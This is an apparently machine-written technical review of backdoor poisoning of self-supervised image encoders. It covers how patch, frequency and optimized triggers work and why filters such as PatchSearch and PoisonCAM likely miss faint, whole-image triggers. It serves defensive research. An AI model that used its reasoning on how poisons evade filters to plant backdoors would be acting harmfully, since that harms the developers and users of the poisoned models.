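# Whether imperceptible poisons evade training-set filters in self-supervised image pretraining

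## How unlabeled images are poisoned and how a filter tries to remove the poison

In self-supervised pretraining, developers train an image network on unlabeled pictures. The trained network, called an encoder, turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Developers collect the pictures in bulk, often from the public web, and reuse the encoder for many tasks.

Collecting data this way leaves room for a backdoor attack by data poisoning. An attacker adds a small number of altered pictures, the poisons, to the collection, each carrying a pattern called the trigger. The resulting encoder works normally on ordinary pictures, but a classifier built on it assigns a picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), which describes itself as the first study of these attacks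 on self-supervised models, used a visible square as the trigger. It also pointed out that the size of unlabeled collections makes inspecting them for poisons impractical. Defenders have therefore turned to training-set filters, which flag suspect pictures and delete them before the final training run. The best-known filters search for a visible patch or a cluster of odd embeddings. It is less clear how well they work when the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

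### Training on two views of one picture

The attacks in this literature target contrastive learning. Training software makes two altered copies of each picture, called views, by applying random augmentations (cropping, recoloring, flipping and sometimes blurring). The encoder turns both views into embeddings, and an optimizer adjusts the encoder to make the two embeddings more similar. After hundreds of passes over the collection, pictures with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

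An encoder could meet that demand trivially by giving every picture the same embedding, so the training objective needs something to prevent it. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a survey, give the usual choice, the InfoNCE loss. Write z_i and z_i⁺ for the embeddings of the two views of picture i. The loss for that picture is

L_i = −log [ exp(z_i · z_i⁺ / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]

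where the sum runs over the matching view and the views of the other pictures in the batch. The loss falls when the two views of picture i agree, and it falls when picture i moves away from the rest. The temperature τ sets how heavily the closest pictures count. SimCLR and MoCo, two standard methods, work this way. BYOL and SimSiam do without the comparison to other pictures and avoid the trivial solution by making the two branches of the network asymmetric and blocking the gradient through one of them. The backdoor literature calls all four contrastive. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, describe them through two shared properties: alignment, which draws the views of one picture together, and uniformity, which spreads different pictures over the embedding space.

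Labels are used only after pretraining, when the developer typically freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on its embeddings of some labeled pictures. For example, *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) fits a single linear layer using 1% of the labels in ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 training pictures in 100 classes.

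### How the trigger becomes tied to a class

Suppose an attacker wants the encoder to treat images containing a trigger as trucks. The attacker collects pictures of trucks and adds the trigger to each one, with no labels to falsify. During pretraining, the optimizer aligns two views of each poisoned image. Sometimes one view contains the trigger and the other shows mainly the truck, so alignment directly pulls the trigger and truck together. If the trigger covers the whole image, both views contain it along with parts of the truck. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), alignment then makes the trigger appear as a semantic feature of the target class, much as a wheel or cargo bed would be for trucks.

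Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, put this into a small model. Let f(x) be the embedding of a clean truck picture and f(r) the part of the embedding that comes from the trigger. Assume that the poison's embedding is a mixture of the two, (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r), with α between 0 and 1. The similarity between the two views of the poison then expands to

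(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

where a plus sign marks the second view. The squared terms compare the truck with itself and the trigger with itself. The bracket compares the truck with the trigger, and an optimizer that raises the whole sum has a reason to raise the bracket too. The assumption of a clean mixture holds only approximately, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so this is an explanation of the mechanism rather than a proof that an attack will succeed. It does show why augmentation matters so much to an attacker. If cropping or blurring wipes the trigger out of one view, little is left in the bracket to raise.

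Uniformity, the tendency of training to push different pictures apart in embedding space, also applies to the poisons. Sun and colleagues argue that this can weaken the link between trigger and class. If the link holds, a picture of a cat with the trigger on it is embedded near the trucks, and a classifier trained only on clean labeled pictures classifies it as a truck. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that are classified as the attacker's class.

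### What the attacker controls

In the data-poisoning threat model, the attacker controls only a small part of the training set. He does not know which contrastive method or network architecture the victim will use, or how the victim will train the classifier. Sun and colleagues let him gather some unlabeled pictures of the target class from public sources, which seems a modest requirement. He also needs the downstream task to include the target class. The experiments in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) steered pictures to a chosen class only where the poisoned set and the downstream task shared categories.

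Other backdoor attacks assume an attacker with far more control, who trains or retrains the encoder and then gives it to the victim. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such attack, called INACTIVE. Filtering the victim's own training set cannot stop it.

The poison rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is usually 1% or 0.5% in experiments, and all of the poisons come from one class. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, a 1% rate poisons 500 of the 5,000 truck pictures. On ImageNet-100, the same rate poisons every training picture of the target class, and a 0.5% rate poisons half of them. A web collection is unlikely to have a fully poisoned class, because an attacker who can only add pictures leaves the clean ones of the same class in place. The difference matters for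 filters that compare the members of a group with one another, because a group made up only of poisons has no clean pictures for comparison.

### Three kinds of trigger

A patch trigger is a small visible square pasted on the picture. Tejankar and colleagues use squares of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image area, at random positions. Random cropping often cuts the square out of one or both views, which weakens the poison, but patch attacks can still succeed against contrastive learning.

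A frequency trigger is a faint periodic pattern. To add it, the attacker converts the image into frequency components, changes the strength of a few of them and converts it back. The pattern repeats across the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it. CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, places its pattern in the color channels, where changes are harder for people to see than changes in brightness.

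An attacker can optimize a trigger instead of making it with a fixed recipe. In BLTO, the attack of Sun and colleagues, the attacker trains a small network to generate the perturbation while simulating the victim's pretraining. The perturbation varies from image to image, so a filter cannot search for a single shape or frequency. The attacker limits the perturbation's strength by capping how much any pixel value can change.

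### What "imperceptible" means in numbers

That bound is the simplest measure of how faint a poison is. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each color channel, so a maximum-change bound of 8/255, the one Sun and colleagues set, means that no value may change by more than 8 in either direction. The bound does not limit how many pixels change.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average change instead. Take the difference between the original and the altered picture at every pixel, square the differences, and average them to get the mean squared error (MSE). Then

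PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

in decibels, and a higher figure means a fainter change. If every pixel moves by exactly 8, the MSE is 64, and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64), or about 30.1 dB. No picture that respects the 8/255 bound can score lower. Halving the change adds about 6 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns. For two matching windows x and y it is

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

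where μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² the variance, σ_xy the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Averaged over the image, it equals 1 for identical pictures.

Zhang and colleagues measured several attacks for their CIFAR-10 comparison:

| Attack | Kind of trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack of Saha and colleagues | patch | 16.2 | 0.874 |
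| CTRL | frequency | 32.4 | 0.903 |
| BLTO | optimized | 29.7 | 0.842 |
| INACTIVE | optimized | 35.9 | 0.963 |

CTRL's 32.4 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps per value, and BLTO's 29.7 dB to a little over 8. The BLTO figure is odd because the published bound implies a minimum of 30.1 dB. Either Zhang and colleagues measured images that had been changed by more than 8/255, or they computed PSNR in some other way; it is unclear which. The BLTO figure also comes from CIFAR-10 images, while the CTRL figure is an average over three other small-image datasets, so the 2.7 dB gap is weak evidence of a difference between the attacks.

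The visible square scores higher on SSIM than BLTO does, because a patch leaves most of the picture untouched while BLTO disturbs the texture nearly everywhere. A single score can therefore be a poor guide to what people see. Zhang and colleagues call both CTRL and BLTO relatively stealthy, yet their comparison of attacks does not class BLTO as invisible. They asked five trained raters, briefed on what triggers look like, to sort poisoned ImageNet pictures from clean ones, with 50 of each per attack. The raters mistook 31.2% of the CTRL pictures and 22.4% of the BLTO pictures for clean, compared with 2.4% for the patch and 50.6% for INACTIVE; guessing would give about 50%. INACTIVE is Zhang and colleagues' own attack, so they were not neutral judges of its rivals. Still, "imperceptible" in this literature seems to mean that a casual viewer would miss the change, though a person who knows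 what to look for will often catch it.

### The filter, and two defenses that resemble it

A training-set filter removes suspected poisons before the final encoder is trained. In PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues' filter against patches, the defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data, then uses it to give each image a suspicion score or to narrow the search to the most suspicious groups. The defender deletes the flagged images and trains a new encoder from scratch on the rest, which requires a second pretraining run. The two encoders may differ in architecture and training method. It can help to choose a first encoder that is easy to attack, because the filter has little to detect if the backdoor fails to take hold.

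Results tables often list two other defenses beside filters. One inspects a finished encoder for a backdoor, for example by trying to reconstruct a trigger from the network's behavior. The other screens inputs at test time and rejects images that seem to carry a trigger. Unlike a filter, neither has to find 650 poisoned images among 127,000 in the training set.

Sun and colleagues tested BLTO against seven defenses, but only ASSET filters the training images. Three of the others inspect a trained model (Neural Cleanse, SSL-Cleanse and DECREE) and three try to repair one (CLP, I-BAU and knowledge distillation). A filter may still catch an attack that defeats those six. An attacker may also use a fainter trigger in the poisons than at test time, and only the fainter version appears in the images the filter examines.

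### What a good filter leaves behind

Poisons are rare, so even a small error rate on clean pictures produces many false alarms. In a set of 127,000 pictures that includes 650 poisons, a filter that flags 98% of the poisons (its recall) and 0.4% of the clean pictures (its false-positive rate) would flag 637 poisons and about 505 clean pictures.

The filter flags 637 of the 650 poisons and about 505 of the 126,350 clean pictures. The defender deletes all 1,142 flagged pictures, of which about 56% were poisons (a precision of 637/1,142). The mistaken deletions hardly matter here, because they remove less than half a percent of the clean data. Thirteen poisons remain, about one in 9,700 of the surviving pictures. These round figures are close to the average that Tejankar and colleagues report for PatchSearch on patch triggers.

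If recall drops to 10% and everything else stays the same, the filter removes 65 poisons and misses 585, and the poison rate falls only from 0.51% to 0.46%. If recall stays at 98% but the false-positive rate rises to 30%, the defender discards about 37,900 clean images to catch the same 637 poisons, and precision falls below 2%. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate. A filter that flags images at random has a recall equal to its false-positive rate, so a filter whose recall is no higher than its false-positive rate has failed, however many poisons it removes.

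### Two tests of evasion

A claim that a faint trigger evades filters has to pass two tests. The first is the filter's recall on a realistically poisoned training set. Poisoned images should make up at most 1% of that set and carry the trigger at the strength the attacker would use in training, and the filter should use an encoder trained on the same set. An experiment that uses equal numbers of clean and triggered images, or an encoder the attacker built, does not measure this recall.

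The second test is the ASR after the defender has retrained on what the filter leaves. Low recall is harmless if the attack was too weak to plant a backdoor, and even a filter with high recall may leave enough poisons to plant one. Only retraining shows whether the filtered data still produces a backdoor, but it requires a full pretraining run, so this test is the easier one to skip.

The ASR also needs to be compared with that of a clean encoder, because clean encoders make mistakes too. Tejankar and colleagues leave the target class's own pictures out of the count, and their clean encoders score well under 1%. Sun and colleagues report about 10% on CIFAR-10 for encoders with no backdoor, presumably because their count includes the target class, which makes up a tenth of the test pictures. An ASR of 10% after filtering would therefore mean that the backdoor survived in the first experiment,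 but that the filter fully succeeded in the second.

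## PatchSearch and PoisonCAM: looking for a small patch

PatchSearch and its successor PoisonCAM look for the colored square that Saha and colleagues pasted on their poisons. Saha and colleagues paired each of ten target classes with a different square, and later papers mostly reuse those pairs. The attack works far better with some pairs than with others. Without a defense and at a 0.5% poison rate, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), who introduced PoisonCAM in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, measured an ASR of 63.9% for rottweiler and 9.3% for pickup truck. Most published figures are averages over the ten pairs, so they mix effective backdoors with ones that barely worked.

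Saha and colleagues also proposed knowledge distillation as a defense, which requires trusted pictures that the defender knows are clean. The defender trains a second encoder, the student, to imitate the backdoored encoder, the teacher, on the trusted pictures alone. None of those pictures contains the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to copy the teacher's response to it. The defense works against the patch but lowers accuracy on clean pictures. For a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) pretrained with MoCo-v2 at a 1% poison rate, distilling on trusted pictures equal to a quarter of the training set reduces the ASR from about 34% to 0.8% and accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. With trusted pictures equal to only 5% of the set, the ASR still falls to about 1%, but accuracy drops to 32.1%.

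How well distillation works also seems to depend on the kind of trigger. When Sun and colleagues gave the student the entire clean CIFAR-10 training set, the ASR of their optimized trigger, BLTO, fell only from 90.3% to 81.1%.

PatchSearch needs no trusted images or labels, and the defender need not know the trigger or the target class. In the MoCo-v2 setting above, Tejankar and colleagues used it to cut the ASR to 1.0% while keeping accuracy at 49.4%.

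### From clusters to a poison classifier

The idea behind PatchSearch is that a patch trigger is small but largely determines a picture's embedding. If the defender cuts the trigger out and pastes it on other pictures, their embeddings should change. Pasting an ordinary piece of a picture should have much less effect.

After training the first encoder, the defender uses k-means to sort the suspect pictures into 1,000 clusters, assigning each picture to the cluster center nearest its embedding. On ImageNet-100, the clusters average about 127 pictures each. They stand in for the class labels that the defender lacks. Tejankar and colleagues expect the poisons to gather in a few clusters, because an encoder that has learned the trigger gives similar embeddings to the pictures that carry it.

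The next step locates a candidate trigger in a picture. Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image classifiers, estimates how strongly each feature map in a late layer of the network affects a class score, then uses those estimates as weights to sum the maps into a heatmap of the picture. Grad-CAM normally requires a trained classifier, so PatchSearch replaces the class score with the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the center of its cluster. The defender then cuts out the square window, 60 by 60 pixels by default, that contains the hottest values. In a poisoned picture, this window should contain the trigger. In a clean one, it contains whatever ties the picture most strongly to its cluster, such as a dog's face.

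The defender then pastes the window on 1,000 test pictures and counts how many switch to the cluster the window came from. Write t_i for the window cut from picture x_i, c(x) for the cluster of a picture, F for the set of test pictures, and x ⊕ t_i for a test picture with the window pasted on it. The poison score is

score(x_i) = number of x in F with c(x) ≠ c(x_i) and c(x ⊕ t_i) = c(x_i)

The test pictures come from near the centers of their clusters, so they are hard to move into another cluster. Some of them can be poisoned. Pasting a dog's face onto pictures of ships should leave most of them in their clusters, while pasting a working trigger onto the test pictures should move hundreds of them into one cluster.

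Only one picture in 200 is a poison, so the defender searches in rounds rather than scoring every picture this way. In each round, the software scores two random pictures from every remaining cluster, gives each cluster the highest score found in it, and drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters. The first round scores 2,000 pictures, the second 1,500, the third 1,125, and so on. The total is 2,000 / (1 − 0.75) = 8,000 pictures, about 6% of ImageNet-100.

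The defender keeps only the 20 highest-scoring of these 8,000 pictures and uses their windows to train a poison classifier. The classifier, a slimmed-down ResNet-18, learns to separate ordinary training pictures from copies with one of the 20 windows pasted on at random. Some of the "ordinary" pictures are mislabeled poisons, so the defender limits their effect by leaving out the highest-scoring tenth, using strong augmentation and stopping training early. The defender then averages five such classifiers, runs them over the whole training set and deletes every picture they flag. This last stage is necessary because the poison score alone ranks pictures too unevenly. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored the entire set, a cutoff low enough to catch most poisons also caught many clean pictures in some cases.

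The search takes about an hour and a half on ImageNet-100, compared with about 16 hours for pretraining, so the extra pretraining run accounts for most of the defense's running time.

### Results on patches

The filter finds nearly all the poisons in the three settings where Tejankar and colleagues report detection figures. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which is larger than ResNet-18 and has a different design, and MoCo-v3 is the version of MoCo used to pretrain it.

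| Encoder, method, poison rate | Recall | Precision | Pictures removed | ASR before | ASR after | ASR of clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 | 42.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | 34.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3, 1.0% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 | 51.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The ASR after filtering comes from encoders retrained on the filtered set, so the experiment measures both recall and the survival of the backdoor. Much of the 1.5% in the last row probably does not come from the attack. At a 1% poisoning rate, every picture in the target class is poisoned, so the filter removes nearly the whole class from pretraining. Even without a trigger, the retrained encoder then mistakes 0.9% of other pictures for that class, compared with 0.3% before filtering.

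The filter also worked against several variations of the attack. When the attacker pasted five squares on each poison instead of one, covering about a quarter of the picture, filtering and retraining reduced the ASR from about 40% to 0.8%. With squares of 100 by 100 pixels, about 20% of the picture, the ASR was 50.6% before filtering and 0.7% after. When the attacker targeted a class from Food101, a set of food photographs, by adding 700 poisoned food pictures to ImageNet-100, the filter found 99.7% of them. On CIFAR-10, where the trigger was 8 by 8 pixels, deleting the highest-scoring tenth of the clusters removed every poison, so the final classifier was unnecessary.

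All these tests used opaque squares. The defender has to guess the size of the square, because a window of the wrong size either cuts up the trigger or includes too much of the surrounding picture. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and comparing the relative standard deviation of the poison scores, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio is low at a poor size, where most pictures get similar scores, and rises when a few poisons score far above the rest. In every case they tried, with windows from 10 to 200 pixels wide, the size with the highest ratio also put the largest number of true poisons in the top 20. They used this procedure against the larger squares.

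A defender cannot know in advance whether the data contains poisons, so the effect of filtering clean data matters too. On clean ImageNet-100, PatchSearch deletes about 6,000 pictures, or 5% of the set, which is several times more than it deletes from a poisoned set. This is probably because the 20 top windows then contain ordinary objects and textures, and a classifier trained on them flags pictures of many kinds. Accuracy on pictures with a patch pasted on them falls only from 64.6% to 63.2%, and Tejankar and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary pictures as small too.

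### Why a weak backdoor is hard to find

PatchSearch failed in one of the four settings that Tejankar and colleagues tried. With a ResNet-18 pretrained by MoCo-v2 at a 0.5% poison rate, only 52.5% of the top 20 images were poisons, compared with 96.5% or more for the other encoders. This encoder also had the lowest undefended ASR of the four, at 14.2%. They conclude that the attack on it was too weak for PatchSearch to detect.

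The connection exists because the poison score depends on the encoder's response to the trigger. If a pasted trigger moved test pictures at the same rate as the ASR, it would move about 140 of the 1,000. It probably moves fewer, because the test pictures sit close to their cluster centers. A conspicuous object cut from a clean picture might move as many, in which case clean pictures would fill the top of the ranking.

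A comparison between two target classes supports this. With ViT-B and MoCo-v3, 32 test pictures were enough for poisons to fill the top 20 when the target was rottweiler. When it was ambulance, poisons made up only 20% of the top 20 with 32 test pictures and 80% with 1,000. The ambulance backdoor is much weaker, with an ASR of 9.6% in runs by Qian and colleagues, who used the same kind of encoder and the same poison rate. Using more test pictures or scoring more pictures per cluster can partly compensate for a weak backdoor. For ambulance, scoring four pictures per cluster instead of two raised the share of poisons in the top 20 from 80% to 95%.

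A backdoor with an ASR of 14.2% can still do harm, even though it is too weak for the filter to work well. Tejankar and colleagues solved this by filtering the data with a different encoder, a ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3, which had learned the trigger well. They then trained the ResNet-18 with MoCo-v2 on what remained, and its ASR fell to 0.8%, against 0.7% for a clean encoder. This works only if the defender has an encoder that learns the trigger strongly. Tejankar and colleagues knew which encoder to use for patches, but a defender facing an unknown kind of trigger would have to guess.

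The backdoor also takes time to form. In a BYOL encoder with ambulance as the target, the ASR was about 1% after 40 epochs (passes over the training set), 6% after 60 and 21% after 100, and it rose little more by epoch 200. A defender can therefore save some compute by stopping the search encoder's training early, but if they stop too early, there will be no backdoor to detect.

### i-CutMix, which suppresses the patch without finding it

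Tejankar and colleagues combined PatchSearch with i-CutMix, an augmentation for unlabeled data that pastes a random crop of one picture onto another during pretraining and adjusts the loss according to each picture's share of the area. Used alone on ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, i-CutMix reduced the ASR from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Combined with PatchSearch, it reduced the ASR to 0.4%. Fine-tuning the whole backdoored network on the clean labeled pictures, with no other defense, left an ASR of about 14%.

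They tested variations of i-CutMix to see what stopped the trigger, using rottweiler as the target. Without a defense, the ASR was 28.5%. The full method reduced it to 5.4%, and pasting the crops without adjusting the loss reduced it to 2.1%. Replacing the crop with a black box left the ASR at 26.9%, and a box of random noise left it at 29.9%. So covering part of the picture was not enough; the pasted material had to come from real pictures. They attribute this to crops from other pictures pushing the encoder to rely on the whole picture instead of any small region. As a check, they computed the poison score on clean encoders and added up the highest scores from all the classes. With i-CutMix, the total was 71% lower for ResNet-18 with BYOL and 45% lower for ViT-B with MoCo-v3.

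If that explanation is right, it gives little reason to expect i-CutMix to work against a pattern that covers the whole picture, because a pasted crop leaves the rest of the pattern in place. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix only on patches.

i-CutMix weakens the backdoor that PatchSearch relies on, so the defender has to leave i-CutMix out when training the search encoder and use it only in the final training run.

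### PoisonCAM hides the trigger instead of tracing it

Qian and colleagues kept PatchSearch's overall plan but replaced its Grad-CAM step, which they found often missed the trigger. Their replacement, cluster activation masking, blacks out part of a picture and checks whether the picture's cluster changes. If the blacked-out part contains the trigger, the picture should move from the trigger's cluster to the one it would otherwise belong to.

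For each picture, the software makes 256 copies, each with a different random window of 60 by 60 pixels set to black. It embeds the copies and assigns each to a cluster. Most windows miss the trigger, so most copies stay in the same cluster, η*. Copy j then gets an outlier score

a_j = 1 if the copy leaves η*; otherwise a_j = (d_j − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

where d_j is the distance from the copy's embedding to its cluster center, and d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances among the 256 copies. The second case gives partial credit to a window that hides part of the trigger and shifts the embedding without changing the cluster. With m_j as the mask, equal to 1 inside the blacked-out window and 0 elsewhere, the attention map is

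A = Σ_j m_j a_j / Σ_j m_j

so each pixel receives the average score of the windows that covered it. The candidate trigger is the window with the highest total attention. The defender then continues much as in PatchSearch, with pasting, pruning and a final classifier. There are small differences: the poison score counts every test picture that changes cluster, whichever cluster it moves to, and a cluster's score is the sum of its pictures' scores instead of the maximum.

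Qian and colleagues ran both filters on the same poisoned ViT-B encoders. The table shows their results alongside the original PatchSearch results for the same kind of encoder.

| Poison rate | Filter | Recall | Precision | Pictures removed | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, original | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, re-run | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 | 4.8% |
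| 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 | 0.7% |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, original | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 | 1.5% |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, re-run | 99.0% | 20.9% | 10,741 | 2.0% |
| 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 99.1% | 64.3% | 2,215 | 1.1% |

PoisonCAM improves greatly on the re-run of PatchSearch but differs little from the original PatchSearch figures. Qian and colleagues used the published PatchSearch code but trained their own encoders, because no trained ones were available. The gap between the two PatchSearch runs may come from the encoders or from some detail of the setup. Either way, these figures are better evidence that PatchSearch's results vary from run to run than that masking beats Grad-CAM in general. PoisonCAM does perform better in the fairer comparison, where both methods use the same encoders.

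The re-run also gives some idea of how PatchSearch degrades. For rottweiler, the backdoor was strong (63.9% ASR), yet only 10% of the top 20 windows contained the trigger. Filtering and retraining still reduced the ASR to 0.4%. Apparently, a couple of correct windows were enough for the classifier to find most poisons, though it also flagged many clean pictures. PatchSearch worked less well for other targets, reducing the ASR only from 52.4% to 24.5% for laptop and from 22.2% to 15.1% for pirate ship. PoisonCAM reduced them to 2.4% and 0.2%.

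Qian and colleagues mention CTRL, the frequency attack, among earlier work, but all their experiments use patches.

### A faint pattern at each step

Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that "our defense assumes that the trigger is patch-based" and smaller than the objects of interest, and that this may limit it against future attacks. A faint pattern over the whole picture violates both assumptions. Neither they nor Qian and colleagues report testing their filter on a frequency or optimized trigger, and Sun and colleagues did not try PatchSearch or PoisonCAM on BLTO. The failure described below is therefore inferred from how the filters work, not measured.

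Clustering is the step most likely to still work against an imperceptible trigger, because k-means uses only embeddings and assumes nothing about the trigger's shape. If the model learns the backdoor, the poisons should land in or near the clusters of the target class, where their own content would put them anyway. They may mix with clean pictures of that class, as the embeddings of Sun and colleagues suggest for BLTO, but there could still be a cluster with many poisons for a later step to find.

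The first failure comes in locating the trigger. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 60-pixel window covers about 7% of the area. A pattern spread over the whole picture isn't concentrated in any one window, so the Grad-CAM window will probably land on part of the object, such as the wheel of a truck. Masking a window of that size leaves 93% of the pattern and most of the truck, so the masked copies should nearly all stay in one cluster. PoisonCAM then ranks the windows by distance, rescaling even tiny differences to fill the range from 0 to 1. It will always produce a candidate window, even if the picture contains nothing that a window could isolate.

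The filter loses the signal at the poison score, because a poisoned picture should score much like a clean one. The pasted window contains a small piece of the pattern along with a piece of truck, and the other 93% of the test picture contains no pattern. A strongly learned frequency trigger might still move a few test pictures, because random cropping trains the encoder to respond to parts of the pattern. But those crops fill the whole view after resizing, whereas the pasted window occupies a corner. BLTO's perturbation also varies from picture to picture, so a piece taken from a truck is not what the generator would have added to a ship.

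A larger window does not solve the problem. A 200-pixel window would cover about 80% of the picture and include most of the pattern, but also most of the truck. Pasting it would turn nearly any test picture into a picture of a truck, and so would pasting a window from a clean truck picture. The larger patches in the experiments of Tejankar and colleagues did not have this problem because they were opaque squares that replaced what lay beneath them. A window that fits such a square contains the trigger and almost nothing else. To isolate a faint pattern in the same way, the defender would have to subtract the original picture, which only the attacker has. Choosing the window size by relative standard deviation cannot help if no size separates the poisoned pictures from the clean ones.

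If the scores carry no information about poisons, pruning may remove a heavily poisoned cluster in the first round based on the scores of just two pictures. In a set with 0.5% poisons, 20 pictures chosen without regard to the trigger would include 0.1 poisons on average. The classifier would therefore most likely have no true triggers to learn from, whereas it had at least a couple in the re-run by Qian and colleagues.

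Even with 20 true poisons, the last step would be badly suited to the task. The defender trains the classifier on pasted squares, which have edges and visible contents that a faint poison lacks. The software also resizes each window to between 20 and 80 pixels, which changes the spacing of a periodic pattern, so the classifier would be trained on many frequencies other than the one in the poisons. Strong color and sharpness augmentations would further weaken the pattern, especially one placed in the color channels.

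The clean-set experiment suggests that if the search finds no trigger, the filter should delete about 5% of the pictures, roughly as it does on clean data. If poisons are no more likely to be deleted than other pictures, recall will also be about 5%, or 33 of 650 poisons, and the poison rate will not change. Recall in a single run could differ a good deal from 5%, because all the poisons belong to one class, which the classifier might flag unusually often or hardly at all.

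### An outside test on a stronger patch attack

The closest published test uses a visible trigger. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran PatchSearch against their own attack. Each poison places a picture containing the trigger beside a clean picture of the target class. The trigger is one of the usual squares, a random four-by-four grid of colors. They poisoned about 650 pictures in ImageNet-100.

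PatchSearch removed 38,710 pictures with MoCo-v2, at 46.3% recall and 0.8% precision, and 28,666 with SimSiam, at 49.1% recall and 1.2% precision. Chen and colleagues label these totals as poisons removed, but they must include clean pictures because the set contained far fewer poisons. The totals correspond to false-positive rates of about 30% and 22%, so PatchSearch did better than random deletion, but not by much, and the defender loses between a fifth and a third of the training data. The defense lowered the ASR from 84.8% to 61.0% for MoCo-v2 and from 97.1% to 77.1% for SimSiam. Distillation on trusted data reduced the ASR of the same attack to under 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy.

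A weak backdoor cannot explain this result, because the undefended ASR was very high. Chen and colleagues do not say which step failed. The composite layout may be responsible, because half of each poison shows a real object of the target class, and the heatmap could highlight that object instead of the square. Chen and colleagues also built a version of the attack with a blended trigger, which they class as invisible. It reached an ASR of 88.2%, against 82.3% for the patch version in the same comparison, but they do not report testing PatchSearch on the blended version.

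Both outside runs of PatchSearch thus had much lower precision than the original, even though both used visible patches. Tests of PatchSearch on a frequency or optimized trigger therefore need an ordinary patch attack on the same setup as a control. Without one, low recall could result from a poor run of the filter as easily as from a trigger that evades it.

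## CTRL: a frequency trigger tested with two embedding detectors

A filter can search for pictures with unusual embeddings without locating the trigger inside them. Li and colleagues tried two detectors of this kind, activation clustering and SCAn, on CTRL, their frequency attack. Other researchers had developed both for supervised training, in which every picture has a label. Both detectors did badly on CTRL, but neither test measured how much poison would remain in a real training set after filtering.

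### A ripple across the whole picture

CTRL strengthens a few frequency components in a picture's two color channels by a fixed amount and leaves its brightness channel unchanged. Each component is a regular wave, so this adds a faint, evenly spaced ripple of color over the entire picture.

The ripple survives cropping because it repeats. Li and colleagues make each training view by taking a random crop that covers 20% to 100% of the picture and resizing it to a standard size. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels takes up 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a small crop can easily miss it, but every crop contains part of the ripple. Enlarging the crop stretches the ripple and flipping reverses it, but neither removes it.

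A test on the patch attack supports this explanation. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a patch at a random position gave an ASR of 33.2%. When Li and colleagues fixed the patch in the lower-right corner, where crops often cut it off, the ASR fell to 10.5%, roughly the same as for a clean encoder.

Color augmentation threatens the ripple more than cropping does. Turning a view gray discards both color channels and nearly all of the ripple. Li and colleagues turned a fifth of the views gray, so both views of a poison kept their color about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which was evidently enough for the attack to work.

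### Entanglement and its lower bound

The ripple appears in most views alongside parts of the target object, so training gives the two similar embeddings. Li and colleagues call this entanglement. They measure it by the similarity between a clean picture of the target class and a triggered picture from another class. From the mixture model described earlier, they derive a lower bound:

E[f(x̃*) · f(x)] ≥ α − ε / (2(1 − α))

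- x is a clean picture of the target class, such as a truck.
- x̃* is a picture from another class, such as a cat, with the trigger added.
- f gives a picture's embedding, scaled to length 1. The product of two embeddings is then 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- E is the average over random choices of the two pictures.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight in the embedding of a triggered picture.
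- ε is the shortfall from perfect alignment: two views of one picture have a similarity of at least 1 − ε.

The proof starts from a poisoned truck, whose two views must have a similarity of at least 1 − ε. When that similarity is expanded, the truck-with-truck and trigger-with-trigger terms cannot exceed (1 − α)² and α², so the truck-with-trigger terms must make up the rest. This gives f(x) · f(r) ≥ 1 − ε/(2α(1 − α)), where f(r) is the trigger's embedding. The embedding of a triggered cat is a mixture of cat and trigger. Uniformity makes cats and trucks unrelated on average, so the cat part adds nothing to the similarity with trucks. The trigger part adds at least α(1 − ε/(2α(1 − α))), which is the bound.

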